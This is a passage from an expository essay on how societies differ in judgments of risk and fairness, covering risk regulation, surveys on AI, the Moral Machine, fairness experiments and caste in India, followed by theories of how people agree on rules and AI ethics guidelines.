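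Many European countries collect little information on ethnicity, which makes unequal effects hard to prove. In the United States, a 2010 law requires lenders to report on applications from small businesses, including those owned by women and minorities, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has postponed compliance until January 2028.

### What political neutrality requires

A similar dispute has arisen over what chatbots say about politics. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and guidance issued in December 2025 directed them to put these requirements into contracts. One reason given in the order is that an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes. Supporters can argue that taxpayers should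 not fund partisan tools and that companies remain free to sell other models to private customers. Critics reply that the order is partisan, since it lists ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias as examples of ideology but no comparable ideas from the right. They also fear that companies will change their public models to keep government contracts.

Developers have tried to measure neutrality more evenly across the political spectrum. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, phrased from a range of liberal and conservative positions. Signs of bias included a model presenting political opinions as its own, covering only one side or dismissing the user's view. Bias appeared mostly in answers to emotionally charged questions. A month later, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic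 policy and another for an essay defending a Republican alternative. The test measured whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough, whether they acknowledged other views, and whether the model refused either request. Both companies used AI models to grade the answers, and those models may share the biases they are meant to detect.

Such tests can find a model that writes a good essay for one party and a weak one for the other. They are less useful when the evidence favours one side, because a model that gives both sides equal support will mislead people. Suppose a business owner asks a government chatbot why banks reject black-owned firms more often. An answer that mentions only credit histories leaves out evidence of discrimination, and one that attributes the whole gap to systemic racism claims more than the figures can prove. A truthful answer would give the size of the gap,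 say how much of it credit scores and income explain, and describe the competing explanations for the rest. Some readers would still call it biased, because they disagree about whether a short credit history is a neutral fact about a borrower or a result of earlier injustice.

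## How judgments of risk and fairness differ between societies

People in different countries differ in how much risk they accept and what they call fair. Different values are one possible explanation, and there are three others. Institutions, including legal systems, shape what people expect and whom they trust. Wealth and exposure to risk also matter, because a medical chatbot offers more to someone without a doctor than to someone who has a good one. People who share values can also disagree about the facts. Researchers have compared societies using safety rules, opinion surveys, games played for real money and hypothetical car crashes, and some of these methods separate the explanations much better than others.

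### British and Dutch limits on industrial risk

Great Britain and the Netherlands are similarly rich, and both have chemical plants near crowded towns. *Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005) compares how the two countries use numerical criteria to control the risk of major accidents. The table gives the main criteria for risk to the public at about that time.

| | Great Britain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
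| Highest yearly risk of death for one person | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 at a new house |
| Highest yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,500,000 |

The Dutch criteria look 100 times stricter for individuals and 500 times stricter for large accidents, but Ale found that the two countries ended up with very similar risk levels and land use around plants.

The legal traditions explain part of this. A British company below the upper limit must still reduce its risk as far as is reasonably practicable, whereas a Dutch company that met the limit had much less left to do. According to Holmes's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, the British regulator also expects companies to follow authoritative good practice whatever the estimated risk. The Dutch figure for large accidents was only a guide, and local authorities could exceed it if they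 gave reasons.

Identical risk figures can also be misleading, because countries may use them differently. Britain and the Netherlands have both used an annual risk of death of one in a million. In Britain, risks below that level are considered broadly acceptable, while in the Netherlands it was a legal maximum. Dutch officials started from the death rate of children aged 10 to 14, about 1 in 10,000 a year, and decided that industry should add no more than 1% to it.

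Britain and the Netherlands are a small sample, and they learn from each other. When the Dutch labour ministry was planning risk criteria for workers, it had Rimington, McQuaid and Trbojevic (2003) describe the British experience. The comparison still shows that different rules do not prove that two publics want different levels of safety. Rules can also change faster than a national culture. *The changing nature of communication and regulation of risk in Europe* describes how regulatory scandals over some 20 years made the public distrust regulators, and how governments then phased out their consensual style of regulation.

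### Cultural theories of risk

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people choose which dangers to worry about in ways that help them defend the way of life they prefer. Egalitarians fear industrial pollution, which gives them grounds to blame big companies. Individualists play down the same risk because regulating it would restrict markets. Hierarchists fear disorder and trust the experts in charge. Fatalists see little point in worrying about what they cannot control.

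Psychologists got weak results when they tested these types with questionnaires. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found in the 1990s that a person's type explained at most about a tenth of the variation in how large people thought a risk was. In a 1998 study of 129 residents of Norwich in England, Claire Marris and colleagues could assign only 32% to a single type. Qualities of the hazards, such as dread, predicted people's ratings of risk far better. That comparison is a little unfair to Douglas and Wildavsky, because asking how dreadful a hazard is comes close to asking how risky it is, while a question about equality or markets doesn't mention the hazard.

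Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and colleagues replaced the four types with two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian, and ran experiments. In one, published in 2009, they surveyed about 1,850 Americans on nanotechnology, which most of them knew little about. People with opposite outlooks gave similar answers when they were given nothing to read. After reading the same balanced information, an estimated 86% of hierarchical individualists thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 23% of egalitarian communitarians. In 2012 the group reported that, among 1,540 Americans, people with opposite outlooks disagreed more about the dangers of climate change when they had more scientific knowledge and better numeracy.

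Kahan argues that people adopt the factual beliefs that fit their group. Critics reply that readers may instead start from different expectations. Someone who has often seen companies hide dangers can reasonably give more weight to the warnings in a balanced text without being biased. The 86% and 23% figures describe people at opposite corners of the two scales, so differences across the whole population are smaller. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where these outlooks are closely tied to party loyalty. It is therefore better evidence of why Americans disagree with one another than of why they disagree with South Koreans.

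### International surveys on AI

In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The share who were mainly concerned was about 50% in the United States and Italy but 16% in South Korea. All three countries are rich, so wealth cannot explain that gap. Trust in one's own country to regulate AI effectively varied even more: it was 89% in India and 22% in Greece.

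The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG asked about 48,000 people in 47 countries, between November 2024 and January 2025, whether they were willing to trust AI systems. In emerging economies, 57% said they were, compared with 39% in advanced economies. People with few doctors, lawyers or teachers nearby may expect larger gains from AI. People in emerging economies may also have heard less about AI's failures, or trust institutions more in general. The sample may also explain the gap, because the researchers recruited online, and internet users in poorer countries tend to be younger, richer and better educated than the rest of the population.

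Neither survey included a question about what chance of an AI catastrophe people would tolerate, and that figure can't be worked out from the answers. Someone worried about AI may still accept a small risk for a large benefit, and someone optimistic may never have thought about catastrophe. To learn what risk people would tolerate, researchers have to ask about specific probabilities, as in the Chinese survey on self-driving cars. Both surveys also predate the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

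### Inequality from luck and from merit

People answering a survey question may imagine different facts. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) left much less room for this. For the study, the polling firm Gallup presented a real decision in 2018 to about 65,000 people in 60 countries, which together hold 80% of the world's population. Two workers had done a job online, and one had received $6 (adjusted for local prices) while the other had received nothing. The respondent could leave this as it was, change it to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3.

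The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of three versions. In the first, a lottery had decided who got the money. In the second, the more productive worker had received it. The third also used a lottery, but sharing the money reduced the total, so an equal split left each worker with $2.

They measured the result with the Gini coefficient, which here is 1 if one worker keeps everything, 0.5 for the middle option and 0 for equal shares. The average was 0.26 higher when the inequality came from merit rather than luck, as if about a quarter of respondents had switched from splitting the money equally to leaving it all with one worker. Making sharing costly raised the average by only 0.05. Most people in this experiment cared much more about how the inequality arose than about the cost of redistribution, which economists often cite to defend inequality.

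Countries differed most in how they treated inequality caused by luck. Norwegians left the least inequality in place when a lottery had decided who got more, and the Chinese left the most. Merit made the least difference to people's choices in India and China, and the most in Canada and Australia.

Each respondent saw only one version, so the researchers cannot tell what any individual believes, but they can estimate how common three views are in each country. Egalitarians share equally even when one worker did better. Libertarians accept the inequality even when it came from luck. Meritocrats accept it only when it came from performance. If 70% of a country's respondents leave the better worker with more and 25% leave the lucky worker with more, then 30% are egalitarians, 25% are libertarians and the remaining 45% are meritocrats.

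*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that, by this method, the United States and Norway have similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States has more libertarians and Norway more egalitarians. Meritocrats are more common in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.62 between their share and the logarithm of national income per head. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, which announced the study's publication in September 2026, most people in China and India opposed redistributing what others had gained by chance.

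The experiment controls the facts about two workers, but not how respondents understand "luck". Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, says in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that some cultures have no such thing as luck, because everything that happens has a meaning. A respondent who thinks this way may believe the lottery winner was meant to win. The researchers also don't know whether living in an unequal country leads people to accept inequality or whether people's acceptance of inequality keeps their country unequal. And dividing $6 between strangers is very different from deciding who gets a loan or a hospital bed.

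### Bargaining in 15 small societies

Norway and China are both large states with schools, markets and courts. By contrast, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *Economic Man in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, studied 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Their main tool was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish second player would therefore accept any offer above zero, and a selfish first player would offer almost nothing.

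No society played that way. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Students in industrial countries usually offer a little over 40%. Lamalerans must hunt whales together, and they divide each catch by detailed rules. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players refused offers of more than half. In those societies, accepting a large gift creates an obligation, which a person may prefer to avoid.

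Age, sex and wealth did not explain how individuals played, either within or across societies. Average offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from cooperating outside the family. This supports the idea that people carry the habits of their institutions into new situations. But with only 15 societies, a few unusual ones can strongly affect the pattern, and because markets were not randomly assigned to villages, the pattern does not establish that trade caused the higher offers.

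### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the best-known comparison of moral judgments about AI, analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors to the Moral Machine website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people in each group, their age and sex, whether they were crossing legally, and their social status.

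Worldwide, visitors had strong preferences for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's. Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by the strength of the nine preferences and found three clusters:

- A Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- An Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
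- A Southern cluster contains Latin America together with France and some territories it once governed.

The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare people of high status. Those from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

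The project's website compares countries on a scale from 0 (the weakest preference among 117 countries) to 1 (the strongest). *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses the site's scores for four countries.

| | United States | Mexico | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
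| Sparing higher status | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means that its preference for saving more people was the weakest of the 117. It does not mean that Japanese visitors were indifferent to how many people were saved, or that they preferred more deaths.

Visitors to the site chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of any country. Awad and colleagues point out that the clusters match established cultural groupings, which makes the pattern less likely to be an accident. The match doesn't show what elderly villagers without internet access would have chosen. If young, well-connected people resemble one another across borders, the results may understate how far countries differ.

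The question also pushed people towards discrimination, because they had to pick a victim. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating both groups equally, and most people chose it when the groups differed in characteristics such as sex or status. This preference is closer to the rule that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which would forbid self-driving cars to choose between people based on personal features such as age.

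In a second study on the same website, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), 70,000 people judged three versions of the trolley problem. In each, sacrificing one person saves five workers from a runaway trolley. In the first, someone diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one worker. In the second, the side track loops back to the five, but the single worker's body stops the trolley. In the third, someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Averaged over countries, 81% accepted the first sacrifice, 72% the second and 51% the third. The order of acceptance was the same in all 42 countries.

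Willingness to sacrifice one person to save others varied considerably between countries. Comparing the United States with China or Japan exaggerates the difference between East and West, because the United States was among the most willing Western countries, while China and Japan were among the least willing in Asia. Willingness was higher in countries where people can easily find new friends and partners, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 across 23 countries. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy and so risk losing friends, which matters more where friends are hard to replace. If so, the differences between countries partly reflect the social consequences of holding an unpopular opinion.

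This sample was also skewed, since about a third were college-educated young men. *Small-scale utilitarianism* studied a farming community in Nicaragua, a population viral websites rarely reach, and found high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save five.

### Caste and missing data in India

These experiments measure people's preferences using categories that researchers chose, and those categories may not suit every society. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 36 experts and activists and examined how organisations were using algorithms in India. They concluded that methods for making AI fair rest on assumptions that often do not hold there.

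To test a model for fairness, testers have to know which groups to compare. American testers usually compare people by race and sex. In India, caste and religion are among the most important divisions, and a surname, district or occupation can reveal them. A model could pass every test that compares men and women and still treat Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system, worse than others.

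Another assumption is that the data describe the people affected. Many Indians, especially poor and rural women, were not online. Others shared a phone with their family, so a record that seems to describe one customer may describe four people. A fairness measure calculated from such records would leave out anyone missing from them. Suppose a lender has data on 9,000 of 10,000 men in a district but only 3,000 of 10,000 women, and approves half of each recorded group. The approval rates are equal at 50%, yet 4,500 men and only 1,500 women can get a loan.

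A third assumption is that people harmed by a faulty system can complain and be heard. Sambasivan and colleagues found that many people in India regarded AI as a sign of progress and rarely questioned it, and that developers sometimes held themselves to lower standards there than they would in the West. When surveys find high trust in AI, part of the reason could therefore be that people have heard about few failures.

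Interviews with 36 specialists can show that a method would miss a serious harm, because one clear case is enough, but they cannot establish what 1.4 billion people think is fair. Much of the problem the specialists describe is also a lack of factual knowledge. An American tester who learned how caste works might well agree that the model was unfair, without changing any of their values.

### Disagreement within a society

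*Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) asked 197 people, recruited through an online survey service, about ten possible uses of AI. About half judged AI in five professional roles, such as lawyer or telemarketer, and the rest judged five personal uses, all related to health or food. Participants said whether each system should be developed, whether they would use it, why, and what would change their minds.

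The average scores imply that 84% of answers favoured developing the personal uses and 59% the professional ones. Support ranged from 93% for an AI that plans meals to 38% for one that teaches in an elementary school. Opinion on an AI lawyer was split almost evenly. Telemarketing was the only job for which people were more willing to see an AI developed than to use it themselves.

Mun and colleagues also classified the reasons people gave. Cost-benefit reasons concern consequences, such as saving time or giving more people access to advice. Rule-based reasons concern the act itself, such as the belief that children need a human teacher. Cost-benefit reasons appeared in more than 90% of the explanations about the meal planner and an AI for computer support. Rule-based reasons were most common for the two least accepted uses, the AI teacher (30%) and the AI lawyer (22%).

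The difference matters to anyone trying to win people over. In about half of the answers, people named better performance as something that could change their minds, but fewer errors will not satisfy a parent who thinks "a human touch is 100% necessary". It is unclear whether people oppose an AI teacher because they hold a rule, or dislike the idea first and then look for a rule that justifies it.

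After allowing for other characteristics, women and other non-male participants were about 24 percentage points less likely than men to favour the professional uses. People with a lot of experience of discrimination were about 18 points less likely to favour them than the comparison group. Frequent users of generative AI were more favourable, and people who knew more about AI ethics were less favourable. These estimates are rough because there were only 197 participants. The comparison between professional and personal uses is also partly a comparison between health uses and all others. An AI model sorted the reasons, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to nearly perfect.

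In a larger experiment in 2022, Christoph Kern, Frederic Gerdon and colleagues asked members of the German Internet Panel, a long-running survey based on random samples of the population, to judge the fairness of decisions in areas such as lending and hiring. The researchers gave them short descriptions that varied in how much of the decision was automated. People thought a human decision based on an algorithm's recommendation was about as fair as one made mostly by a human alone, and they thought both were fairer than leaving the decision to the algorithm. The size of the difference depended on the situation. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, they can attribute the difference to the human's role, but they can't tell whether people valued human judgment in itself or expected it to produce fewer mistakes.

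### Variation within and between countries

Bechert and Osberg (2026), in *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, measured how much of the world's disagreement about fair pay is between countries. They used a 2019 survey in which 51,582 people in 34 countries said what the head of a large national company and an unskilled factory worker should earn. The median respondent in the average country thought the head should earn about five times as much as the worker. In the United States in 2024, the median chief executive of a listed company actually earned about 372 times as much as a production worker.

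Only 4.9% of the variation in these ratios was between countries. The rest was within countries, and most of that came from the fifth of each population who favoured the largest gaps. Bechert and Osberg conclude that majorities in most countries have similar preferences, and that national averages differ mainly because some countries have a more extreme minority.

The measure weights extreme answers heavily. If 99 people say that an executive should earn five times as much as a worker and one says 500 times, that one person accounts for about 99% of the variation. The question also covers only the top and bottom of the pay scale and, unlike the experiment with two workers, does not separate luck from merit. The small differences between countries on this question do not show that they differ as little about everything else.

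Still, most disagreement lies within countries, even when national averages are far apart. In Pew's survey on AI, 50% of Americans and 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI. If the two countries had equal populations, the difference between them would account for about 13% of the variation in answers, and disagreement within each country would account for the rest. Even between India and Greece, which were 67 points apart on trust in their own country to regulate AI, the difference between countries would account for only about 45% of the variation under the same assumption.

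Differences between countries can decide policy even when they account for only a small share of the variation in people's views. Suppose 40% of one country and 60% of another of equal size would accept AI teachers. Only 4% of the variation lies between the two countries, but a referendum would ban AI teachers in the first and permit them in the second. National averages are therefore useful for predicting laws, even though they are a poor guide to what a particular citizen thinks.

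### Which explanations each study can test

A study can rule out an explanation only if the researchers held it constant or varied it deliberately.

| Evidence | Held constant | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| British and Dutch limits | Roughly, wealth and type of industry | Law, public values, copying |
| Kahan's nanotechnology experiment | The information people read | Values, earlier beliefs, trust in sources |
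| Pew and KPMG surveys | The wording of the question | All four explanations, and who answered |
| Two workers and $6 | Who earned what, why, and the cost of sharing | Values, habits learned from institutions, ideas about luck |
| Moral Machine | Who would die in each crash | Values, habits, who visited the site |
| Mun's ten uses of AI | The description of each use | Values, expectations about how well AI would work |

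The experiment with two workers gives the best evidence that value priorities differ, because people disagreed even though they had the same facts. The researchers also asked respondents whether the rich in their country owed their position to hard work, luck, family background and other causes. The answers were uncorrelated with what people did with the $6, and both helped to predict whether they wanted the government to reduce inequality. The full paper, *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), finds that beliefs about the cost of redistribution mattered less for these policy views than either. Kahan's work suggests that values influence beliefs about the facts, but this result suggests that, on income at least, values and beliefs can vary separately.

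A few studies have directly tested a cause of people's values. *Attitudes to inequality* describes an American trial that randomly assigned children aged three and four to a full-time pre-school, a programme for their parents or neither. More than two years after the trial ended, the pre-school children were more egalitarian than those who had received neither. Institutions can therefore change what people consider fair, so differences in schooling may partly explain what look like differences in national character.

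The evidence on the effect of wealth is weaker. Rich countries have more meritocrats and less trust in AI, but they also differ from poor ones in education, democracy and much else. None of these studies tested experimentally whether making people richer changes their judgments.

### Why disagreement does not prove relativism

Many international differences in judgments of risk and fairness do not involve a moral disagreement, so these differences support moral relativism less than they seem to. Moral relativists hold that a moral judgment is true or false only by the standards of some society, so two societies can reach opposite verdicts without either being mistaken.

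Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice to 2% of patients. People reject it in a city where doctors give dangerous advice to 1% of patients. People welcome it in a district with no doctor, where 5% of patients suffer serious harm because they go untreated. Both groups apply the same principle of choosing whatever harms fewer patients, but they have different alternatives to the chatbot. Such differences could partly explain why people in emerging economies trust AI more.

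Other differences remain when the facts are the same, and the dispute over luck is probably one of them. Such differences don't show that both sides are right. As Dworkin argued, the claim that a question has no correct answer needs its own argument. Visitors to the Moral Machine from unequal countries were more inclined to spare executives over homeless people. Many people would call that a prejudice the visitors had absorbed, and would not accept that a homeless person's life is worth less in some countries than in others.

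The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave relativists and other sceptics a better argument in *Ethics* (1977). He thought moral codes vary because people come to approve of the way of life they already follow. He thought this explained the variation better than the idea that some societies perceive moral truths and others miss them. His explanation fits the bargaining games well, and also the correlation between a country's inequality and its people's acceptance of it. But beliefs about disease have also followed local custom, and some of them were false. Showing where a belief came from weakens the case for it only if the people who hold it have no better reason to give.

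Agreement doesn't settle moral questions either. People in all 42 countries judged the three trolley cases in the same order, which may reflect a moral truth or merely a shared quirk of human psychology. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that preferences are facts about people, so adding them up cannot by itself show what a machine ought to do. For example, it argues, a survey of preferences would also record widespread racial and ethnic bias, and a car designed to follow the results would act on it. A defender of such surveys can reply that governments learn from them which rules the public will tolerate, and Awad and colleagues claim little more than that.

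Relativism also gives developers less guidance than it seems to. "Follow local values" is a clear instruction only if the locals agree, and most of the disagreement about fair pay was among people in the same country. *What should AI see?* (2022) warns that building the majority's intuitions into a machine may lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities. In India, for example, both a lender that adopted the prevailing view of caste and a Dalit applicant who objected to it would be following local values.

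## How people can agree on rules without agreeing on reasons

A society can adopt a rule without first settling the moral dispute behind it. Some people oppose large pig farms out of concern for animals, others because of the antibiotics or the smell, and all of them can vote for the same limit on herd size. Political theorists have described several ways to reach such agreements, which differ in how much the parties must have in common.

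### Overlapping consensus

Rawls asked how a just society could be stable when its citizens hold different religious and moral views. His answer, developed in a 1987 article and in *Political Liberalism*, begins with principles for a limited subject, such as the constitution. Supporters present these principles without relying on any one religion or philosophy, and citizens then check them against their own outlooks. If people with each of the main reasonable outlooks find their own moral reasons to support the principles, they have what Rawls called an overlapping consensus.

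Rawls's main example was religious toleration. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other mostly where neither side could win. Rawls called such a truce a modus vivendi. It lasts only while the balance of power holds. Later, many believers came to think that forced faith is worthless, so they supported toleration even where their own church was strong. Rawls hoped other truces would develop in the same way, as people who lived under fair rules came to value those rules.

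People could support the same rule about AI for different reasons. Suppose a city uses an algorithm to decide welfare applications, and lets anyone who is refused appeal to an official who can reverse the decision. A follower of Kant may support the rule because people are owed reasons, a utilitarian because appeals catch mistakes, and a follower of ubuntu because officials should treat applicants as fellow members of a community.

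The method fails when people share principles but weigh them differently. Rawls listed three political values that bear on abortion: respect for human life, the equality of women and the continuation of society over time. In a footnote, he wrote that any reasonable balance of the three would give women a right to end a pregnancy in the first three months. Many opponents of abortion accept all three values but balance them differently. Rawls later said that the footnote expressed his opinion and was not an argument.

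### Agreement on a particular case

In "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how judges with opposed theories of law often reach the same verdict. They compare the case with earlier ones on which everybody agrees, give the narrowest reason that explains the decision, and stay silent about anything deeper. This avoids telling the losing side that its most basic beliefs are wrong, and it lets the law change as opinions do.

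The philosopher Stephen Toulmin observed an American commission set up in 1974 to protect people who take part in medical research. Its 11 members largely agreed about which experiments were acceptable but gave different reasons for their votes.

People could also support Amsterdam's decision to stop its welfare algorithm, Smart Check, for different reasons. Some could object to a city ever profiling welfare applicants, and others only to this model, because it was biased and hardly better than caseworkers. They did not have to decide whether a fairer and more accurate model would be acceptable.

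Leaving the reasons unsettled causes trouble when a new case comes up. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), a majority of the US Supreme Court held that a medical school could not reserve places for minority applicants, and a different majority held that universities could consider race. Only Justice Lewis Powell belonged to both majorities. No other justice joined his argument that universities may seek a diverse student body, and lower courts disagreed for 25 years about whether it was binding. Sunstein accepts that narrow reasoning can also leave an injustice in place, because people may need a more ambitious theory to see that a settled practice is wrong.

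Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. This is common in constitutions and, more recently, in statements of AI ethics.

### Compromise

People can compromise without sharing a principle or even agreeing on which outcome is right. Each party works out what will happen without a deal, then gives up something to get an outcome it likes better.

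The European Parliament wanted to stop the police from using live facial recognition in public places, but national governments wanted to allow some uses. As a compromise, the European Union's AI Act bans the police from using it there, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or finding a suspect in certain serious crimes. Someone who considered every exception a violation of rights could still vote for the Act if the alternative was no limit at all.

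Even when the arguments and evidence are the same, the terms of an agreement depend heavily on what happens if talks fail. Suppose a hospital wants to let an AI screening tool miss up to 20% more cancers, and a patients' group wants a limit of 5%. If the hospital can do as it likes without a deal, the group may have to settle for 18%. If the hospital needs the group's consent to use the tool, the hospital may accept 7%.

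A compromise may harm people who had no say in it. In 1787, the delegates who drafted the American constitution agreed to count three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in Congress, which gave slaveholding states more power over the people they enslaved. The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit argued in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010) that people should refuse any deal that sets up or maintains an inhuman regime, even for the sake of peace.

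### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

In 1947, while a United Nations commission was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO asked thinkers from various countries what such rights are based on. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, wrote the introduction to their answers. He recalled a meeting where someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The supporters replied that they did agree, but "on condition that no one asks us why".

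Maritain was certain that his own justification, based on natural law, was the true one, but he thought people could reach the same practical conclusions from false premises. The drafters took a similar approach. An early version of Article 1 stated that nature had endowed human beings with reason and conscience, and Brazil proposed adding that God had created them in his image. P. C. Chang, the Chinese delegate, argued for leaving such claims out. The final text states that human beings "are endowed with reason and conscience" but does not specify by whom.

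The General Assembly adopted the Declaration in December 1948 by 48 votes to none. Six communist states, Saudi Arabia and South Africa abstained. Saudi Arabia objected to the freedom to change one's religion, and South Africa had begun to introduce apartheid. Most people under colonial rule had no delegate. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, who studied the records of the UNESCO survey, found that most of those who answered were Western and that the UN commission made little use of the results. Maritain's story is therefore better evidence that people with opposed philosophies can agree on rights than that the whole world agreed on them.

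The Declaration was not legally binding, and governments found it much harder to agree on binding treaties. The UN adopted them only in 1966, and split the rights between one treaty on civil and political rights and another on economic and social rights. The United States has ratified only the first, and China only the second.

### What AI guidelines have in common

Companies, governments and other organisations have published hundreds of statements of AI ethics. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 of them and found what they called a global convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (not doing harm), responsibility, and privacy. Transparency appeared in 73 documents and justice and fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all 84.

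Later reviews of more documents found similar results. Ienca and Vayena examined 116 documents for the Council of Europe in 2020 and reported that justice and fairness varied less between regions than any other principle. In 2023, Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 guidelines, about three-quarters of which included fairness or a related idea.

These figures measure how often words appear, and organisations can use the same word for different things. Drawing on the 2019 review, Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) separates differences in why organisations support a principle from differences in how they interpret and apply it. Organisations that support fairness for different reasons are doing what an overlapping consensus requires. But the review also found that they disagreed about what the principles meant, whom they applied to and how to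 carry them out. A company that thinks fairness means an unbiased procedure would build a different system from one that thinks it also covers who profits from AI.

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, objected in 2019 that high-level principles "hide deep political and normative disagreement". Medical ethics also relies on a few vague principles, but doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have long experience of applying the principles and can lose their licence for ignoring them. Mittelstadt argued that AI developers have no comparable shared aim, tradition or accountability. His comparison also gives some reason for hope, since vague principles can become useful when institutions work out what the principles require.

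Giving two parties the same case tests whether they really agree. ProPublica and Northpointe both wanted risk scores to be fair, but they reached opposite verdicts on COMPAS. Shared wording still rules out some conduct. For example, a lender that openly preferred one race would violate almost any fairness guideline. Critics can also hold an organisation to the wording it signed.

The claim that the agreement is global is even weaker. Gabriel notes that private companies wrote the largest share of the documents in the 2019 review, and that Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Later authors may have copied earlier ones, which would explain some of the similar wording in different regions.

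### How agreement thins as a rule becomes specific

The American dispute over lending shows where supporters of fairness part company.

| Rule for a loan model | Who would object |
|---|---|
| Treat applicants fairly | Almost nobody |
| Never treat applicants differently because of their race | Supporters of credit programmes for disadvantaged racial groups |
| Use no criterion that puts one race at a disadvantage without good reason | People who think only intentional discrimination is wrong |
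| If two models predict repayment equally well, use the one with the smaller racial gap | People who think a lender should ignore race even when choosing a model |
| Accept one percentage point more defaults to halve the gap | Also many who accept the previous rule, because this one costs the lender money |

Support falls in both political camps further down the table, and even small losses add up. If a tenth of the remaining supporters drop out with each new detail, a rule that everyone accepted at first has 59% support after five details and less than half after seven.

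A developer cannot avoid the problem by giving an AI system only general principles, because the system must still respond to particular requests. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites evidence that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial portion of the cases developers use to teach models which answers people prefer. For example, a model told to be honest and kind may have to answer a grieving user who asks whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved her father. Razeghi adds that many choices about how to apply the principles appear only in the answers a model generates in use, so an audit of other texts can miss them. People may therefore approve a set of principles and later object to how a model applies them.

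### Principles that people could fairly accept

Gabriel thinks the search for shared principles is still worthwhile. On this view, developers should look for a fair way to choose principles that lets people keep their different beliefs, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if they found that theory, they could not convince everyone by evidence and argument, so they would be imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. With a powerful technology, that could become a form of domination.

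Gabriel gives three reasons why it is not enough for each society to use its own principles of justice: some widely supported local practices are oppressive, societies with different principles come into conflict, and AI crosses borders. Human rights are a better candidate for worldwide agreement, because people have defended them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian starting points. Rights that forbid harm have wide support but leave many choices open. For example, the right to privacy forbids a medical chatbot from revealing a patient's records but does not settle which patient it should help first. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

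Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. They would probably want AI to be safe, and might want opportunities for human control and special concern for the worst off. Dworkin criticized Rawls in 1973, arguing that a hypothetical agreement does not bind anyone because nobody made it. It is also uncertain which rules people would choose. Harsanyi thought that people who had an equal chance of being anyone would choose rules that produce the highest average well-being, which could leave the worst off with very little.

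Gabriel holds that an overlapping consensus on AI must include people from different cultures, give concrete guidance, and keep its support after people have seen the principles in practice. The guidelines published by 2020 did not meet these conditions, and Gabriel called talk of a consensus premature.

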